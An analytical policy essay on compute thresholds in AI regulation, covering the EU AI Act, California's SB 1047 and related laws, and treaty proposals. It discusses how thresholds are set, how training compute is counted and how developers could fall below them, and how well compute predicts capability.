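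The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the 10^25 threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models". A Commission official gave much the same explanation at a press briefing in December 2023, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The official also said that negotiators had not considered whether the threshold would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, that companies would have to measure their own compute, and that the number could later go up or down. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* complained that nobody could tell which companies the rules were for.

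Bargaining may have mattered as much as analysis. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports suggesting that an earlier draft had a threshold above 10^26. If so, negotiators cut it at least tenfold within a few weeks. Still, the lower figure fits the law better. A threshold well above the compute used to train the most advanced models would have missed some models that plainly matched or exceeded them, which is the Act's test. A threshold of about half of GPT-4's compute also leaves some room for errors in the estimate and for developers who reach similar ability with less compute.

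A threshold based on a reference model is easy to explain, but it is only as reliable as people's knowledge of that model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced California's SB 1047, defended the bill's use of 10^26 in *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press report published by KSL. He argued that the figure excluded many models that current evidence showed to be incapable of critical harm, since developers had already tested the publicly released ones for highly hazardous capabilities. Those tests are a good reason not to set the threshold below the largest tested model, but they don't show how far above that model it can safely go, because no test had covered the larger models that developers could still train without reaching 10^26. Wiener treated the number as temporary, as it was in the executive order.

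### Deriving the number from cost

SB 1047 also required that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of 10^25 and 10^26 operations in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip delivers about 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second (40 per cent of its rated speed), or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. He then added 50 per cent for software bugs, cluster problems and other failures, which brought the cost to $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25.

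With that allowance included, SB 1047's two conditions were almost equivalent in early 2024. A separate clause covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. By Clark's figures, that much compute cost about $31 million, so the cost condition would not have excluded any model that met the compute condition until prices fell by about two-thirds.

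Cost is an unstable basis for a threshold even before prices fall. Clark's estimate for 10^26 operations on Nvidia's previous chip, the A100, was $119 million with no allowance for failures, so a developer training the same model on older hardware would have reached $100 million sooner. The European Commission put the cost of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros, several times Clark's figure for that amount of compute. Estimates this rough are still good enough to show who can afford to cross a threshold. Clark used his to predict that a 10^25 threshold would cover more companies than the EU expected, and he guessed that France's Mistral had already crossed it.

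### A lower number for biology

Executive Order 14110 had a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that crossing it triggered reporting duties to the federal government. A specialised model can become capable in a dangerous field with far less compute than a general one, so a threshold suited to chatbots would miss it. In April 2024, one biological model appeared to exceed 10^23. The threshold was therefore close to the most compute used for any model in its field, as 10^25 was for general-purpose models.

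*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed a different rule. It would cover biological models trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data. It would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible. The second condition is closer to the hazard, since a small model trained on unpublished data about dangerous viruses may be more dangerous than a large one trained on harmless proteins. But someone has to decide which data are sensitive. The order's wording is also hard to enforce. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it may be technically difficult to verify how much biological data went into a model, and a developer whose training data were slightly less than half biological could argue that the threshold of 10^26 applied instead.

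The EU also uses 10^23, but to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines had suggested 10^22, and the final version raised the figure tenfold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The criterion also requires that the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law for now* points out that a biological model can therefore exceed 10^23 and still fall outside the criterion. The figure thus does little to bring biological models under scrutiny in Europe, although it did so in the American order.

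### Borrowing another government's number

SB 1047 and the three state laws that followed all used the order's figure of 10^26. A common number lets companies count their compute once for all the states. It also lets legislatures avoid arguing over the figure without evidence to settle it.

The original justification for a threshold may not hold when a later law adopts it. In 2023 a threshold of 10^26 was above every known model, but a legislature that adopts it three years later has to check whether that is still true and, if not, decide whether to cover the models that have crossed it. Laws may also attach different consequences to the same threshold, and one that suits a reporting duty is unlikely to suit a ban. The order attached reporting duties to 10^26. A 2023 proposal from the Future Society, a policy non-profit, would have prohibited development above that figure, and a 2024 bill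 from the Center for AI Policy would have required a permit.

In June 2026, the federal government tried another approach, an executive order that tells several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to use it to determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (DLA Piper, 2026). *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* reproduces a comment by Dean Ball, whose case for regulating developers came up earlier. He bet that the secrecy was meant to hide officials' failure to agree on anything better than their predecessors' 10^26. His guess is hard to check because the process is classified.

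### A worked example of a safety margin

A rule-maker who can't measure the dangerous level of compute can still state a belief about it and work out what that belief implies. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that advisers think a particular hazard, such as useful help with a biological weapon, will first appear in a model trained with about 10^26.5 operations (roughly 3 × 10^26). They are equally unsure in both directions and describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the exponent follows a bell curve. If they set the standard deviation at 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, there is about a two-thirds chance that the hazard first appears between 6 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^27 operations.

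A threshold catches the first hazardous model if that model's compute is above it. The chance of this depends on how many standard deviations the threshold's exponent is below the median exponent. For a threshold of 10^26, the exponent is 0.5 below the median, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.7 gives 0.71. About 76 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point, so the threshold has about a 76 per cent chance of catching the model. The chance rises to 92 per cent at 10^25.5 and 98 per cent at 10^25.

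The next step is to count how many more models each lower threshold would cover. Suppose developers release 10 models a year above 10^26, 25 above 10^25.5 and 60 above 10^25. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.5 adds 15 models and 16 percentage points of coverage, or about one point per model. Lowering it again to 10^25 adds 35 more models but only 6 points, or about a sixth of a point per model.

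Whether either move is worthwhile depends on the cost of examining models and the damage from missing a hazardous one. If examining a model costs the developer and the regulator $1 million in total, the first move pays for itself in a year when catching the hazardous model is worth more than about $93 million, and the second when it is worth more than about $580 million. Examinations continue every year, but the hazard first appears only once. If the rule has to run for five years before then, the break-even values are five times as high, at about $470 million and $2.9 billion. Compared with the $1 billion in damage that the state laws use to define a catastrophe, the first move still looks reasonable and the second doubtful, unless deaths are likely or the catastrophe would be much larger. Both moves look worse if scrutiny often fails to prevent the harm.

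These results depend heavily on the spread, which is the number advisers are least able to defend. In the table, the median stays at 10^26.5 and only the spread changes.

| Spread, in orders of magnitude | Caught at 10^26 | Caught at 10^25.5 | Caught at 10^25 | Threshold needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| 0.7 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 2.2 × 10^25 |
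| 1.0 | 69% | 84% | 93% | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| 1.5 | 63% | 75% | 84% | 1.1 × 10^24 |

If advisers are fairly confident, with a spread of 0.4, lowering the threshold from 10^25.5 to 10^25 raises the share of cases caught by less than one percentage point, so the change is not worth making. With a spread of 1.5, the same change raises it by more than nine points. Wider uncertainty therefore calls for a larger margin, even when the best guess stays the same. To catch 95 per cent of cases, the threshold has to fall from 6.9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 as the spread grows from 0.4 to 1.5, a factor of more than sixty.

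The results also depend on the median. If it is really 10^26, half an order of magnitude lower than assumed, every threshold catches fewer cases, with 10^26 catching only half of them and 10^25.5 catching 76 per cent. The median is also likely to fall as training methods improve, so a margin chosen this year will shrink even if the law stays the same.

The example also suggests that legislatures have limited themselves unnecessarily by using whole powers of ten. In the base case, most of the benefit of a lower threshold comes from the first half order of magnitude, down to about 3 × 10^25. SB 1047's fine-tuning clause used that figure, so there is no legal obstacle to an intermediate number.

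### Starting low and raising the number

Regulators can also deal with the uncertainty by planning to revise the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, proposed a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what its successor, GPT-5, was expected to use. Developers would test every model above it for dangerous capabilities. If the GPT-5 generation turned out to be harmless, the government would raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The argument relies on leading models arriving in generations of similar compute and ability, so that regulators can learn something about a whole generation from one round of tests.

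Another reason to err on the low side at first is that the regulator can learn from testing that a threshold is too low. It will receive test results from a number of harmless models, which are grounds for raising the threshold. If the threshold is too high, the regulator learns nothing about the models below it, including any dangerous ones, and may discover its mistake from an accident.

The weak point is the word "harmless". A generation of models can pass without visible harm because the models lack a dangerous ability, but also because nobody with bad intentions has tried yet, the developer's filters have held so far, or the tests were poor. In the worked example, with a spread of 0.7, there is a 24 per cent chance that the hazard appears at or below 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer trains a model of that size, and testers who would detect the hazard nine times out of ten find nothing.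 The chance that the model has the hazard falls to about 3 per cent, which is a strong reason to raise the threshold. If the tests would detect it only half the time, the chance falls to 13 per cent. If the only evidence is a year without an incident, and a hazardous model would have had a 20 per cent chance of causing a visible one in that time, the chance that the hazard is present falls only from 24 to 20 per cent.

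Pistillo and colleagues argue that a threshold below the frontier is unwarranted for now because smaller general-purpose models "have not yet posed extreme risks". This is the weaker kind of evidence. It is a sensible reason not to spend money on hundreds of small models, but it would be a poor reason to stop scrutinizing large models that already receive scrutiny.

A rule for raising the threshold should therefore require tests with a known chance of finding the hazard, and should raise it no higher than the size of the largest model that has passed them. Raising it to the expected size of the next generation would let the first models of that generation go untested. Even good results go out of date, since a better-trained model of the same size may be able to do what the tested one could not. A note in Transformer's article acknowledges this and leaves open whether thresholds should eventually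 rise to keep up with the frontier or fall as smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

### Limits below existing models

Some proposals for international agreements would go further than the domestic laws by prohibiting training above a certain amount of compute, and several set the limit far below what developers already use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four treaty proposals with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. In 2023, for example, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium starting at 10^24 operations. Under their draft treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

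The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an agreement led by the United States and China with these limits:

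- Training runs above 10^24 operations are prohibited. That is about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval and monitoring.
- Further training of a model that already exists is prohibited above 10^23.
- Runs below 10^22 need no approval.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but say that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They choose a conservative compute limit of 10^24 operations because nobody knows which scale is dangerous and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They expect models trained at that scale to be safe with the methods of 2025, and want a buffer in case methods improve. The limit is below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. They defend setting a limit below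 existing practice by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and the developers of many had published the weights. A treaty can't stop people from running those models, but the 10^23 limit may prevent large improvements to them. The 10^22 limit is meant to avoid restricting hobbyists. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach it, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

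The worked example helps explain how someone could accept the same best guess as an American legislator and still arrive at 10^24. The threshold that catches 95 per cent of cases is 1.1 × 10^24 if the spread is 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the threshold that catches 99.9 per cent is 2.2 × 10^24 at the original spread of 0.7. Scher and colleagues did no such calculation, but they have both reasons for a low threshold, since they think the dangerous level is very uncertain and regard a single miss as irreversible. A reader who thinks extinction far less likely, or who puts more weight on the medical and scientific uses of larger models, has little reason to accept such a low limit. The draft does let its technical body exempt activities that it considers safe, and gives medical technology and self-driving vehicles as examples.

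A very low limit is also harder to keep, because it leaves more room for models to improve beneath it. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and limits training runs above 10^22 to techniques on an approved list. The technical director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to it.

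Enforcement limits how low the threshold can go. Sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so the draft requires monitoring of any larger cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 such chips but may miss smaller ones. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable before the other parts of enforcement do. Anyone with half a million dollars of hardware could reach a treaty limit of 10^22 operations in a week.

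## Counting training compute, including when the developer has not disclosed it

Thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations are only useful if somebody can work out how many operations a training run took. Developers estimate the total from a few figures about either the model's design or the chips that trained it, rather than logging every operation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods.

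### Two estimates for one model

The method that starts from the model's design uses this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, called a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

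Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta reports the same total. The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

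Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the training run achieves. Meta's model card, the data sheet that accompanies the model, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, a figure that already combines the number of chips with the time. At the paper's maximum of 16,384 chips, that is about 78 days. NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, the format behind Meta's utilisation figures. Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on how it configured the chips. At 40 per cent:

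30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations

The hardware estimate is about 16 per cent higher. Part of the gap probably arises because the first formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. NVIDIA's operation count for this model is about 9 per cent higher per token than the formula's, which would bring the total to 4.1 × 10^25. The rest of the gap may be idle time. Utilisation measures how fast the chips work while training is running, but the chip-hours probably include time when the run had stopped. Meta's paper lists hundreds of interruptions, 148 of them due to faulty chips. A loss of about 6 per cent of the hours would close the remaining gap. The hours may also include some fine-tuning, so this split is only a plausible reconstruction.

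The gap makes no legal difference here, since both totals are well above 10^25 and well below 10^26. Two other mistakes can be much larger. One is counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only the parameters that such a model uses for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Using the full trillion would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

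The other mistake is to combine a chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers with a utilisation figure for 16-bit training. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so this doubles the estimate. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer can't reduce its total by using shorter numbers.

### What the European Commission counts

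The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". For the lower figure of 10^23, it counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters.

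Under the broader definition, a provider includes:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters;
- the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible;
- the training of any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point.

It can leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access;
- evaluations, red-teaming and other diagnostic work;
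- exploratory research, and failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer throws away;
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, and of auxiliary models such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- operations that the chips repeat only to save memory.

Some discarded work counts toward training compute. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. An experiment does not count if its only use was to inform the staff. The guidelines don't cover a training run that is abandoned and restarted from scratch, but by the same reasoning it would not count if none of its weights or data reach the final model.

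The rule on samples can greatly change the total. Generating text takes only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps a tenth of them, generating them all takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a model of the same size on the tokens kept takes 6 × 10^23. A developer that counted only the training would omit more than three-quarters of the total.

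Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. This allowance is sensible for estimates made before training ends, but it makes the threshold less precise. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25, and its estimate would still be acceptable.

The provider should first estimate training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two-week notification period starts then. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep tracking its compute for the rest of the model's life, because the Commission treats everything the same provider does after the start of pre-training as work on a single model. If a model took 8.5 × 10^24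 operations to train and its provider later plans two updates of 10^24 each, the second will take it over the threshold, and the two weeks start once the provider knows this. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model without a notification and fine the provider.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company that used 5 × 10^24 operations for further training would not become the provider of the modified model.

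The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. An absolute threshold would have caught minor changes to large models while missing major changes to small ones. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model and crosses the threshold takes on the full set of duties for such models, including notification. For other general-purpose models, the company's duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects few companies to cross the threshold at present.

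If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. Had Meta kept its figures secret, the company using 5 × 10^24 operations might well have become a provider and taken on a provider's duties.

The rule also leaves a gap when a model passes the threshold only through two companies' combined compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and a second company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the second company added slightly less than a third of the original compute, so under the rule of thumb it is not a provider. The first company did not make the modified model. The Commission calls the criterion indicative, so it could still decide differently in a particular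 case.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggested a lower figure, 15 per cent of the original compute, for deciding whether the United States should count fine-tuning at all. They calculated from a published scaling law that 14.4 per cent more compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2 per cent, enough to distinguish a real improvement from random variation, and rounded up. They thought counting smaller amounts would be impractical because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

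But one skill can change a lot while average prediction error changes only a little. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute, so a threshold of 15 per cent or a third would not cover it.

### California's shorter rule

California law counts the compute used for the original training run together with any used for post-training or other material modifications of an earlier model. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model is above the threshold of 10^26. The law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

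California's statute doesn't mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or reward models, and it doesn't specify a counting method or an acceptable error. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data. Under the Commission's method, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the total depends on whether generating data is part of the "original training run", which a court might have to decide.

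California also has no one-third rule. Read literally, the sentence would count the original run's compute toward the total of anyone who fine-tunes the model, so a hobbyist's version of a very large open model would be a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer appears to prevent this absurd result by excluding the hobbyist, because it covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations.

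California also doesn't require a developer to report its total training compute. The transparency report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A published report may show that a company considers its model covered, but if there is no report, outsiders can't tell whether the model is below the threshold or the company has miscounted.

### What an accurate count still misses

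A developer can follow all these rules and still report a compute total that understates what its model can do. This can happen with distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student needs less training of its own because it benefits from the training already done on the teacher.

The total for a distilled model depends heavily on how much of its teacher's compute is counted. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on efficient training, lists 1.34 × 10^24 operations for Google's Gemma 3 12B alone, 2.46 × 10^24 with its teacher's forward passes, and 5.80 × 10^24 with the teacher's training as well. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training, but its general rule appears to include the forward passes. All three totals are below the EU threshold of 10^25. If each were four times as large, they would be 5.4 × 10^24, 9.8 × 10^24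 and 2.3 × 10^25, and leaving out the teacher's training would keep the student just under the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques could reduce training compute by up to about tenfold. This figure is rough because some of the evidence compares model sizes rather than training compute, and individual results range from a 60 per cent reduction to a fiftyfold one. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an evasion in which a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student model distilled from it.

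In California, training the teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, but the company wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for a student below 10^26 operations. The EU's duties apply to models on the market, which the Commission takes to include models a company uses internally for a process essential to a product or service. This might cover a teacher that produces a commercial student, but the Commission's guidelines don't address the case.

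Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies. A law could cover every distilled model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or it could use a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. New York's law originally took an approach like the first. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The 2026 amendments removed that clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The change made New York's definition match California's.

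Developers can also save compute through model expansion, which means adding new parameters to a trained model and training the enlarged version. The enlarged model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20 to 76 per cent, with the highest figure coming from an image model. The experiments used models that are small by current standards, such as BERT-Base, where the saving was around 40 per cent. It is uncertain whether the savings would be as large for frontier models.

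When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, it was unclear whether American rules would add the smaller model's training to the total. The Commission's guidelines now explicitly include it, and California's reference to material modifications probably has the same effect. Neither adjusts for the compute saved by expanding a smaller model. If expansion halves the compute needed for a model that would otherwise take 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the total is 7.5 × 10^24, even with all training counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth as a precaution.

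Developers can also move compute from training to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute on a request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can replace a thousand- to ten-thousandfold increase in training compute. They propose adding the equivalent training compute to a model's total, so that a model trained with 10^24 operations but given 1,000 times the usual compute per request would count as a 10^26 model. But the user often controls how much compute each request gets. High running costs limit the tactic for a product with millions of customers, but they are less of an obstacle to someone who needs only a few very good answers.

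| Compute | Counts towards the EU's 10^25? | Counts towards California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Unclear |
| Running a teacher model for distillation | Probably | Unclear |
| Training the teacher model | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a smaller model before expanding it | Yes | Probably |
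| Training compute that expansion saved | No | No |
| Answering users' requests after release | No | No |

### Estimating a run from outside

Outsiders such as Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of large models, have to estimate most totals themselves. If the developer has published the parameter and token counts, they can use the first formula. Otherwise they look for chip counts and training times in company statements or news reports, or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know.

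Estimates of training compute can differ even when the parameter and token counts are published. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, *UberWeb* gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations and *Scaling with Collapse* gives 9.46 × 10^23, which is 31 per cent higher. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, *Scaling with Collapse* gives 1.29 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The simple formula gives 3.5 × 10^24 for the same parameters and tokens, about a third of the threshold.

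The likely explanation is attention, which takes more compute when a model reads longer passages. The higher figure makes sense if Alibaba used very long passages throughout training, but developers usually use those only near the end. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and only later extended them to 128,000.

With a closed model, the uncertainties in each input multiply. Suppose outsiders believe that a company used between 50,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 60 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 30 to 45 per cent. The lowest values give 7.7 × 10^25 operations and the highest give 3.8 × 10^26. The high estimate is five times the low one, and California's threshold falls between them, so outsiders can't tell whether the law applies. The inputs are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest, but the calculation also assumes 16-bit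 numbers and leaves out any reinforcement learning or data generation on other chips.

Test scores are no more precise as a guide to compute. *Scaling with Collapse* lists the same average score, 77.0 per cent, for Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, but by the simple formula the Qwen model took more than three times as much compute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates one missing input, the parameter counts of closed models, from the models' factual knowledge. This could help, but an outsider would still need the number of training tokens. Also, a mixture-of-experts model's factual knowledge may reflect all its stored parameters, while its compute depends on the active ones.

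At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models in Epoch AI's database trained with more than 10^25 operations and none with more than 10^26, but they warned that many models had no public estimate. Such estimates are largely missing for the closed models of 2026. Their developers usually keep the parameter and token counts secret, and outsiders can infer little from the number of chips a company owns about how it divides them between training, experiments and serving customers. Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data add compute that is hard to see from outside, and they also weaken the link between compute and capability.

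Outside estimates remain useful for companies far from a threshold. Schwab and colleagues could use them to place Mistral and Cohere below California's threshold, because a threefold error matters little when the true figure is a tenth of the limit. The estimates are much less useful for the companies the laws were written for, whose models are near or above the threshold.

### Checking the developer's own figure

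Regulators therefore depend on what developers tell them. In November 2026, three civil-society organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they objected that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

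The Commission already has much of the legal power it would need. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand technical documents and commission independent evaluations, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies that don't comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions and use these powers if those discussions fail. Evaluating what a model does can't reveal how many operations went into training it, so officials also need records and people who know how to read them.

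A regulator could start by asking the developer for two estimates of training compute, one based on the model's design and one based on hardware use. Suppose the developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations from the design, but its records show 12 million H100 hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The hardware formula gives 1.7 × 10^25, almost twice as much, and the developer would have to explain the difference. It might have used some of those hours for another model or left synthetic data out of its estimate.

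A dishonest developer could adjust both sets of figures, so officials would also want evidence from someone else. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company has its own record of how many hours it used them. A developer that trains in its own data centres controls those records, so the best independent evidence may be its electricity bill.

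## Checking how well compute tracks capability

Even an exact compute total is only useful if models with more compute are usually more capable. Testing this requires a set of models with known compute and capability scores that were not derived from it. The first step is to measure how closely the two rise together, and the result depends on which models are in the sample. Developers have used more compute each year and have also found better methods, so a sample spanning several years makes some of the improvement from better methods look like an effect of compute. Models released in the same year, or trained with the same recipe, give a fairer comparison.

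The second step is to choose a compute threshold and a capability score that should trigger scrutiny, then count the models the threshold wrongly includes and those it wrongly leaves out. Both counts can be high even if compute and capability are strongly correlated. The correlation may come mostly from differences between tiny models and huge ones, while a threshold has to separate models of fairly similar size.

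### General capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results at once. The fit doesn't use compute or release dates, so the scale is independent of them, as the test requires. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

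On this scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The number k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe, k averages 0.168, so ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. When Ho and colleagues used every model with a compute estimate, whatever its date, k was 0.22, or about 0.51 units for ten times the compute. They had expected this pooled figure to be too high because newer models also have better methods. On these numbers, about a quarter of the apparent effect of compute in the pooled sample is due to something else. That fraction is rough, since each family has only four models and k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families.

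Two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, can be used for a quick check. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists third-party compute estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 3.9 × 10^24 for Claude 2. With k at 0.168, the predicted capability gap is 0.29 units, and the actual gap is 0.20. The prediction puts these two models in the right order but somewhat overstates the gap.

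A regulator trying to catch dangerous models needs to know the highest capability that a given amount of compute can produce, more than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated this ceiling from about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks. It defined the ceiling as the score that 98 per cent of models, after post-training, do not exceed at a given level of pre-training compute. At 10^24 operations, the ceiling was 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions.

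Zhang and colleagues then fitted the ceiling to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. It held up well on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of new models above the ceiling was within two percentage points of the expected share. On mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so one fitted to older models was too low. They call the relationship on the stable tasks "nearly deterministic", which seems too strong. By their own measure, using a model's compute to predict the next period's ceiling reduced prediction error by only about a fifth compared with using a single flat ceiling for all models. That fifth isn't the share of capability explained by compute, because some error would remain even with a perfect ceiling. Each check also covered only the following three months.

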